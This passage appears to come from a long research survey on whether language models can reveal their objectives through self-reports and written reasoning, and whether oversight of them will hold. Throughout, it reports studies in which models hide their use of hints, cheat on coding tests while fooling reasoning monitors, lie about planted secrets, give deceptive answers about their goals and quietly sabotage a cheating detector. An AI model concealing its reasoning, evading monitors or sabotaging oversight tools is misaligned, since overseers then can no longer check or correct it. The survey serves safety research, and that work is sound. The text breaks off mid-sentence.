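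Training also seems to suppress true reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This may be partly because developers teach assistants to deny having thoughts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also finds that models process information about a disturbance before they report it, though it doesn't rule out that this processing begins with detecting an anomaly.

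An anomaly detector can pick up an injected vector because the vector is foreign to the conversation, but an objective acquired in ordinary training would probably not stand out. This is a weakness for oversight, and tools for reading activations may share it.

### The result that would settle it

Atkinson and colleagues come closest to a decisive test, because they examine whether a report and a decision have the same internal cause. They trained pairs of small adapters on the same character's choices. One adapter in each pair sat on top of the early checkpoint, which reported its preferences badly, and the other on top of the later one, which reported them well. Both made good choices. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to choosing (u) and to reporting (v), then compared the two lists:

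Similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

If choosing and reporting both relied on three components in the proportions (3, 1, 0), their similarity would be 1. If reporting relied on them in the proportions (0, 1, 3) instead, it would be 0.1. Across 32 pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In the inaccurate models, the most important components for choosing were 11 layers later than the most important ones for reporting. Nobody has to understand the report to use this method, so it could in principle work where nobody can check the answer.

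The two groups overlapped too much for researchers to judge an individual model with this method. All the accurate reporters were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the checkpoints rather than from accuracy. The preferences were also simple weights that the researchers had planted.

What would settle the matter is an experiment on an objective that a model acquired in ordinary training and that an outsider would not expect. Suppose that a coding assistant tends to get tests to pass by the shortest route, and that researchers find the part of its internal state responsible. They change that part so that the assistant tends to produce working software, without training it on any reports, and ask about its objective in a new conversation. Following Lederman and Mahowald, they also ask about another assistant,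 in a prompt of the same length. The competing explanations predict different answers:

| Explanation | Answer about its own objective | Answer about another assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Changes to match the new behaviour | Stays the same |
| Inference about assistants in general | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The edit biases all its answers | Changes | Changes |

One such edit could succeed by luck, so the pattern would have to hold for many objectives. The model's reports would also have to be more accurate than those of an outsider trained on the same record of its behaviour. The main obstacle is that researchers would have to find a naturally acquired objective inside the model before questioning it, and their tools do not yet do that reliably.

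## Does written reasoning match the reasoning that decides, and will it stay readable?

A model that can't report its objective might still reveal it in the reasoning it writes while working, as long as that reasoning is part of how it reaches its decisions. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, mostly by planting a cause for a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. More recently, they have also studied whether written reasoning will stay informative as models improve, and most of the results so far are discouraging.

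### Slipping the model a note

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave chatbots worked multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A, then a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In April 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The procedure had four steps:

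1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example D.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, treat it as having used the hint.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured C, but others were more worrying. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer and left to decide whether to use it.

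On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that omitted a hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space.

Chance probably explains little of the result either. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it will sometimes switch to C without using the hint. But even if 10 of every 100 switches happened this way, Claude would have mentioned the hint in only 25 of the 90 switches where it used it, or 28%.

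Anthropic then rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model must choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish that never mentions the hint.

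This result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to read a model's objectives from its written reasoning. Training had given the model a new tendency to follow hints whether or not they were correct, and its reasoning presented the resulting answers as medical conclusions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can also misdescribe its own method when there is no hint to leave out. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

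This is probably because the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It could copy its explanations from people's, but had to find its own way of producing the answers. Nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone.

The model gave this account after answering, so the case is evidence about self-reports more than about chains of thought. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used those digits to answer, and the schoolbook description might have been accurate.

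### Whether the hints were too easy

Defenders of monitoring, such as Korbak, reply that a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the test shows little about tasks that need written reasoning. Anthropic accepts much of this, listing among the study's limitations that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning and that multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are unlike real work.

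Two of Anthropic's other findings seem to count against the reply, but neither shows what happens when the misconduct itself requires a lot of reasoning. The models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. When Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems to make it rely more on its written reasoning, the rate of mentions rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at only 28% and 20%. A harder question doesn't make the hint harder to follow, and may just make it a more attractive shortcut.

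Researchers can also measure how much the written reasoning affects the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, let the model finish from each one, and checked whether any added passage clearly shifted the probability of its final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only 15% of the texts on ethical judgements contained such a passage, compared with 42% on a set of very hard science questions, so most texts in both groups had none. The comparison is rough because a larger model answered the science questions, but it fits the idea that the text matters more when the answer has to be worked out.

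Even when a model can't do a task without writing, the text may not contain what an overseer wants to know. An earlier paper from the same group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proves this. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats. I(O; Z | X) stands for the information that the reasoning gives about the output, beyond what the prompt already gives. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then:

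I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

Imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to use either of two algorithms and, independently, equally likely to cheat or not. Its reasoning always names the algorithm but gives no sign of whether it will cheat. The text then carries one bit of information about the program, and all of it belongs to the last term. It carries none about cheating, so a monitor would do no better with the text than without it. More generally, if δ is the accuracy that a perfect monitor would gain by reading the text:

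δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

A text carrying 0.02 natural units (nats) of information about cheating could improve the monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. The working-memory argument, that hard tasks force a model to write down intermediate results, guarantees only that the left-hand side of the first equation is above zero, not that any of the information concerns the model's purpose.

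### Looking for causes that nobody planted

Researchers running a hint test know the cause of the behaviour because they planted it, but overseers usually have to explain behaviour whose cause nobody knows. *Would this change your answer?*, the 2026 paper in which Gemma misread a program because of its variable names, describes a way to find such causes at scale. The researchers ran models on thousands of real users' prompts, 10 to 30 times each. An agent based on Claude Opus picked out surprising behaviour, then repeatedly edited the prompt until it isolated the cause. A separate judge checked each explanation against the record of experiments.

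They used the results to train models to explain themselves afterwards. Some models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Others learned to state in their own words what had caused their behaviour, along with the experiments that supported their explanation.

The yes-or-no training helped every model in every setting, including on planted hints, which were not part of the training. This is encouraging, because earlier training of this kind had usually carried over only from one form of hint to another. But the answers have limited practical value, since an overseer who has already thought of an edit can try it instead of asking the model.

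Training on open-ended explanations would be more useful, but it worked much less well. A model can evidently learn to recognise a cause that somebody suggests without becoming much better at naming one itself. The only notable improvement on new kinds of material was in the hint test, where the larger of the two models, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 0.59, not far above chance, to 0.68. The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of further edits. They helped weaker models but made stronger ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

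### Two proxies for the future

OpenAI found in 2025 that reading models' reasoning worked much better for monitoring them than watching only their actions and answers. This may not hold for future models, whose monitorability nobody can measure yet. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) therefore examines two properties that should affect monitorability. One is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can do a lot this way may leave out its working. The other is controllability, or how far a model can shape its reasoning text when told to, since a model with good control may write text that hides its working.

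Pretraining, the initial training to predict text, mainly affects what a model can do without writing. Developers measure progress in pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out the steps. A likely reason is that human text often gives results without the working. To predict the last number in "37 × 24 = 888", for example, a model has to do the multiplication in its activations.

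draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done. The finding is awkward for developers because lower perplexity is what pretraining is for. They could stop penalising long reasoning, or stop scoring it, at some modest cost. They could hardly stop trying to make their models predict text better.

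Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its ability to reason without writing the steps down. Astra's repeated layers may be an example. But companies choose the architecture, so they could reject a design that improved performance slightly and hid much more of the reasoning.

Controllability depends more on later training. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase it, and so can training on text generated by other models. This is more worrying than OpenAI's March finding that one small model got worse at shaping its reasoning during reinforcement learning. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the November finding is only that reinforcement learning can have this effect. But it would be unwise to rely on reinforcement learning to keep models bad at shaping their reasoning.

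OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The main imperfection is that they measure what a model could do, while an overseer also needs to know what it tends to do. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed. For now, a monitor would still learn a good deal from such a model, but it would be relying on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning.

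### Forty minutes of unwritten mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. In one test, models had to solve increasingly difficult mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

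Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model took. The increase is still nearly sevenfold. If the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said, greater depth alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Astra must then be making better use of each pass, as the findings on pretraining would suggest. In that case, limiting the depth of new models would preserve less monitorability than supporters of the limit hope. But this inference is fairly loose, because the time a problem takes people and the number of computational steps a model needs don't have to rise together.

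The jump changes which tasks the working-memory argument covers. If planning some act of sabotage were as hard as a 20-minute mathematics problem, the earlier models would have had to write part of the plan down, and Astra might not. Competition problems are unusually self-contained, while a saboteur would have to keep track of files, people and security measures, so success at mathematics may overstate what a model could plan without writing anything down. AISI's result removes one reason for thinking that Astra can't plan sabotage this way, but it doesn't establish that Astra can.

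AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网, but still had difficulty when the text ran to tens of thousands of words. That difficulty is some comfort for overseers of long tasks. However, the models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures on how often they omit things without being told to. In separate tests with a monitor that checked only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones.

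AISI predicted in May that oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

### The dispute over Astra

By then Astra had caused a public argument. When OpenAI released the model in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might eventually see it as the start of artificial general intelligence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that models may be becoming safer but harder to monitor. Safety researchers objected that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which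 asked developers to measure and report exactly this kind of change. Pachocki has also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says it takes the decline in monitorability very seriously. But it argues that the main protection against harm from a model released on this scale is the model's underlying alignment, for which there is no substitute. Monitoring gives the company a better view of misbehaviour and adds another layer of protection. OpenAI can also cite its successful test with covert mathematics, although the test covered only problems that Astra couldn't solve without writing.

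Critics welcomed the candour but thought OpenAI was playing down how much monitorability had been lost and how little anyone could be sure of what remained. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the case for treating alignment as the main protection would also weaken, because OpenAI would have less evidence that the model is aligned. According to the same system card, written reasoning plays an important part in how the company develops its models and understands their misalignment.

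AISI's figures, which came three months later, support the critics' view of how much Astra can do without writing, but they don't show how much of its ordinary work it does that way. Settling that would require comparing what Astra writes with what it does across many real tasks, preferably with access that only OpenAI can grant. Constantin reports that in Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the requested reports a filing to the EU's AI Office, which could help if the filings are detailed enough.

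### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Until recently, the standard advice was to protect written reasoning by not scoring it during training. This advice is hard to follow. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally scored the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can come to conceal what a model does even when nobody puts any pressure on the text.

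They propose to train models to write more informative reasoning. Their first paper includes an example of the problem they want to solve. They trained a small model on hard mathematics questions with a faulty scorer that accepted any negative number as correct, while a monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. On a question about two melting snowballs, the model wrote a plausible argument that ended with 1/2, then gave −50 as its answer, and the monitor did not flag it. A version trained with the researchers' extra reward wrote a similar argument and answered 1/2. This was still wrong, as the correct answer was 1/5, but it followed from the model's reasoning.

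The reward works by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. For each attempt, the training program calculates how likely the model was to produce that output after its own reasoning, and how likely it would have been on average after the reasoning from all the attempts. If x is the prompt, zᵢ and oᵢ are the reasoning and output of attempt i, and the average runs over every attempt k:

Reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × ln[P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

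Suppose a coding assistant makes four attempts at a task. In one, it writes that it will just return the two answers the tests expect, and then does so. The resulting program might have a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning, but only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three attempts, which describes general solutions. The average is 0.3, so the reward before adjusting for length is ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98. If the assistant had written only that it would solve the task carefully, the same program might have been equally likely given any of the four pieces of reasoning, making the reward ln 1, or 0. The assistant therefore gets a higher reward for stating that it will cheat than for writing something vague, and the reward can be calculated without defining cheating.

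Training involves no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one. It could still raise its score by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase means it is about to cheat. To prevent this, the method in the October paper by Anwar and colleagues penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. For example, if the model used to write a general solution after promising one, it is penalised when it starts writing something else after the same promise. The researchers apply the reward only to the reasoning and the penalty only to the output. They also give the most informative quarter of the reasoning texts in each group the same reward, so that training concentrates on improving the others.

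If a model did develop a private code, the theory implies that another copy of the same model would be best at reading it, because the copy would interpret the code the same way. But an overseer who used that copy would be relying on the same system they suspect, so it seems better to prevent the code from forming.

### What the training recovered

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. One was a small coding model they had trained to pass visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. They used further tests that the model never saw to find out which of its programs really worked.

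| Model | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to fool a monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the new training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| New training without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating (the share of attempts that cheated multiplied by the share of cheats the monitor missed) fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the new model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. When the researchers combined one model's reasoning with the other's coding, they found that the new model did better mainly because of its plans, which the old model would also have turned into correct programs.

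Detection improved more in another experiment. The researchers trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on invented documents until it concealed product defects from customers and hid its reasons. It denied a defect in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 40% of those denials. After the new training, it denied a defect in 25% of the conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

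The results were weaker for a model that had learned to shorten its reasoning. A judge rated its texts for completeness and readability on a scale of 0 to 4. Shortening had lowered the average on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, and the new training recovered about 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive with the new training for this model, but not in the other experiments.

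The method also helped when nothing had damaged the reasoning beforehand. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a monitor had to predict from part of the reasoning whether a model's response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the model now wrote slightly less. On two similar benchmarks, the gain was about five points.

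A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, but when the researchers deleted any copies they found, monitoring worked almost as well as before. In the coding experiment, before the training, the model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only returned the expected test answers. After the training, its description matched its program more often. On the safety benchmarks, the training did not measurably increase the reasoning's influence on the response. The monitor seems to have improved there partly because the model less often wrote a misleading plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't comply.

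The method is limited for an overseer interested in objectives because it rewards text that predicts what the model will produce, and that text need not explain why. A coding assistant could earn the full reward by writing that it will return the expected test answers, without writing that it prioritizes passing tests over producing working software. Many such statements would still be some evidence of its learned objective, and they would be much easier to collect than readings of its activations.

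The method also addresses only one of the three ways Anwar and colleagues think monitoring can fail, which is that the reasoning lacks the necessary information. The reasoning may instead contain the information in a form that people can't understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt at evasion, and they are especially unsure about models that can do more without writing. Scoring alternative outputs would also take a lot of computation for agents that take many steps. The largest model they trained was GPT-OSS-120B, and nobody has reported trying the method on a model like Astra.

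## Does honesty learned on checkable cases carry over to hidden objectives?

Anwar and colleagues can reward informative reasoning without knowing whether a model cheated. Rewarding truthful answers is harder because somebody has to know the truth. Developers can check whether a model ran the code it claims to have run, but they can't check its answers about objectives nobody has found, which are the ones an auditor cares about most. So developers train honesty on questions they can check and hope it carries over to hidden objectives.

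A model trained this way could learn to say what it believes, or it could learn to admit the kinds of things graders catch. Both habits would earn full marks in training, as the honest reporter and the human simulator did in the vault example. A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that honesty is probably the easiest policy for today's models, but doesn't expect this to hold for much stronger ones. If a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report can be as hard as checking the work itself. Canavan and colleagues found no technique that reliably steers models towards the truth on such tasks.

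### What three papers on self-report training show

In December 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic compared three new papers on training models to admit deception: one by Chloe Li and colleagues on self-report fine-tuning, one by OpenAI on confessions, and one by Wang and colleagues in Marks's group. He sees two ways such training could work. It could correct a model that would otherwise have lied, or it could create a separate output channel, such as a specially marked block of text, in which the model never gains by lying. Written reasoning sometimes works as such a channel.

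Marks thinks correction works and carries over to new situations, but only if the model would have lied in the training examples. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest if it would have said so anyway. This would explain why Chloe Li and colleagues' model disclosed nothing after they trained it only to admit mistakes written into the dialogue. It had admitted those mistakes every time before the training.

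To train a model out of lying, developers first have to catch it lying about something, so honesty training depends on some other method of detecting lies. If a model lied only about its objective and was truthful about everything developers could check, they would find nothing to correct.

Marks found OpenAI's results harder to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without confession training, and OpenAI found no deliberate omissions before or after it. He guessed that the training made confessions more thorough rather than more honest. OpenAI's researchers replied that the experiment with an easily fooled judge was a better test, because the model learned to cheat there and still came to confess nearly every time. Marks suspected it would have confessed without the training too. The OpenAI team expected otherwise but had not run the comparison.

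### Thirty-two dishonest models

Wang and colleagues tested honesty methods on 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. The best single method was to fine-tune a model on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, using material unrelated to the tests. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Three of the five test settings used models that researchers had trained to lie, so learning not to lie about one thing did make models lie less about another. But even the best combination failed to get an honest answer about a third of the time.

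The researchers also tested lie detection, which leaves the model's answers alone and tries to classify them. They scored detectors by AUROC, which can be read as a probability:

AUROC = P(a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest answer)

A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Asking a model whether its own statement was truthful scored 0.82. Using an honesty-trained model as the judge raised the score to 0.88, but it still ranked about one pair in eight in the wrong order. More elaborate methods, including probes and adding an "honesty" vector to the activations, did worse.

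Wang and colleagues trained models to be honest inside a marked block, which served as a separate channel. In some versions, they also trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions. None of these attempts worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. Models still lied in the block about the same information they lied about elsewhere.

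### An observer inside the model

A year later, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) had more success with a related idea. In addition to the usual user and assistant roles, the researchers added an observer that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer shares the assistant's weights, but training rewards it only for accuracy. In one exercise, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation. In another, the observer predicted how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and the researchers checked the prediction against sampled responses from the assistant.

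They then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that were not in its training. These included changing an ethical judgement to suit the user, cheating on coding tasks and claiming to have run code that the model never ran.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Wang and colleagues' honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
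| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data about this assistant scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer was using information from the shared weights, which supports privileged access.

The results are encouraging because much of this misconduct came from an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, without anyone planting it. But the scores come from the probabilities the observer gave to two possible answers. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability, its score fell to 0.823, roughly the same as that of an outside model reading the transcript. The questions also named the behaviour to look for, which an auditor searching for an unknown objective could not do. The observer would have to report the objective without being asked about it specifically.

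*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles more completely. It puts the honest persona in an adapter that stays switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change the main model's behaviour.

### How often auditors find what researchers planted

Most studies of hidden objectives start by planting one in a model. Cywiński and colleagues planted three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word it was trained never to say. Another followed an extra encoded instruction and would not reveal it. A third answered first-person questions as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. In an earlier experiment, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) recovered a secret word that had never appeared in the model's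 training data or prompt, both by prompting the model and by reading its internals, though someone could sometimes guess the word from the model's hints.

AuditBench is larger and harder. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a model that played a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both kinds often confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions, rewrote them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, which made the concealment stronger. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

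An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, making ten guesses per investigation and succeeding if any guess was right. The best tool, which has the model continue many plain-text passages, raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%. That nearly matches the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues, who had reported a success rate of only 53% for the next best tool.

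Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

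### Why planted objectives may be easier to bring out

AuditBench gives some evidence that hidden behaviours are easier to extract from models trained on written descriptions of them, since those models disclosed their behaviour more readily than models trained on demonstrations. Text completion revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of the description-trained models, probably because they were reproducing something like the documents they had read. An objective that emerges by accident during reinforcement learning would not come with 40,000 documents describing it, so it may be harder to extract.

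Another reason is that the concealment may be shallow. Researchers add it at the end with a short burst of training, and a short burst of different training may undo it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internal state. An objective that developed alongside the model's other abilities might be spread more widely. In a small test, Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter got the model to report a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when they planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already there before that training. The lower rate is still well above zero, but an objective from ordinary training would also be in the model before the adapter was trained.

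The people who build the investigating agent's tools also know which behaviour is hidden, even when the agent doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, checking whether the outputs gave useful clues about behaviours they had planted. With a real model, it would be harder to tell useful clues from misleading ones.

### Whether planted models are lying at all

Planted models can also make a lie detector look worse than it is. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many such models may not believe their supposed lies are false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. In either case, a lie detector would be right to find nothing. The researchers examined seven families of existing models and found little evidence in most of them of hidden beliefs that contradict what the models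 say.

The researchers built 13 models of their own and checked the models' beliefs more carefully. One model had learned that its user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, although the task had no obvious connection to the secret. Most lie detectors had far lower balanced accuracy on these models than on models prompted to lie. One classifier that reads activations fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a cut-off chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. An auditor would need some known lies from the suspect model to choose a better cut-off.

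A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity that affects the whole field. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that at least one method can expose.

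### Models that somebody else trained to conceal

Chinese developers have unintentionally created a more natural test. Their models refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 such questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 established facts.

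After honesty training on unrelated subjects, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts over ten answers to each question, up from 26%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned these facts earlier. No method removed all the falsehoods.

It is less clear that the model had become more honest. Training on ordinary chat data also made its answers more truthful, though by less. Filling the prompt with unrelated questions and answers did too, even when these had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues think some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. This helps auditors, but a model with deeper concealment might be harder to disrupt.

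Having the model write the user's next message was among the best tools on AuditBench's planted models, with a success rate of 53.2%, but it made both censored models less honest. Text completion worked in both studies. The censored models are an imperfect stand-in for models with hidden objectives, because their developers chose what to conceal, the researchers knew the facts in advance, and those facts were about the world rather than the models themselves.

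### The case for a general habit of honesty

Supporters of honesty training can reply that the transfer is itself evidence of a general habit of truthfulness. Such a habit would be a simple explanation for why Chloe Li and colleagues' model went from admitting schoolbook errors to disclosing secret instructions. Honesty might spread from narrow training in the same way that misconduct does in emergent misalignment. The best support for the reply is that the training worked much better when the admissions matched the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were correct. That match should not have mattered if the model had learned only to sound contrite.

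Other experiments showed much narrower learning. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, got models to lie in 12 kinds of situation, then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on a wider mixture of lies did not help. The models seem to have learned what particular kinds of lie look like, since learning to recognise one false claim of inability helped with another, but learning to recognise factual lies did not help with role-play.

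Hopkins and colleagues suggest three explanations. The model may have no access to the cause of its answer, in which case it is being trained to report something it can't know. Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes. A model playing a company spokesman may also hold different beliefs while it plays the part. Only the first explanation would count directly against self-reports of objectives, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 or more without the training, which suggests that ability matters a great deal. But in these tests the pressure to lie usually came from the prompt, where a capable model could read it.

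*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with a general habit of honesty. Its experiment trained models on either true or false answers to questions such as whether an author was male or female, then tested them on unrelated material, including the censored questions. Both kinds of training changed the models' behaviour in the same way. If models had a single trait of honesty, the two should have pushed it in opposite directions. Researchers who see honesty improve after training therefore need to check that training on falsehoods doesn't produce the same improvement.

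My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it treated these findings as a refutation, because the studies trained different things.

The observer's training, which covered a wide range of questions about the assistant, carried over better than the training Hopkins and colleagues used, which taught models to label lies. Broad practice at describing oneself accurately may carry over to cases where practice at labeling lies does not.

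### An experiment that could separate the two

A decisive test needs objectives that nobody planted, and reinforcement learning can produce candidates. In an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research, also described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a model learned to cheat in real coding environments and then began to misbehave in other ways. It gave deceptive answers about its goals, and when the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it quietly made the detector worse. Control models that were penalised for cheating did not change in this way. The researchers had not trained the model to deceive or sabotage, but they had given it documents about ways to cheat, which a cleaner test would leave out.

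Researchers could train many such models and establish each one's objective before questioning it. As with the CoinRun agent, they would do this by putting the model in situations where the possible objectives lead to different actions. They would then train some copies to answer unrelated, checkable questions honestly, and give other copies the same amount of ordinary chat training or training on false answers. An interrogator who didn't know the objective would question all the copies. The interrogator would also question models that had no such objective, to measure false admissions.

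If honesty is a general habit, the copies of the model with honesty training should disclose objectives that researchers didn't plant about as often as they disclose planted ones, and the copies without that training should not. If the honesty-trained copies disclose only planted objectives, their earlier successes probably depended on how researchers had planted those objectives. A model that fails to disclose its objective may be concealing it or may not know it, so the researchers would also need to test whether the model's internal state contains the information.

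The test would need a lot of models. Suppose that n models with different objectives all disclose them. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

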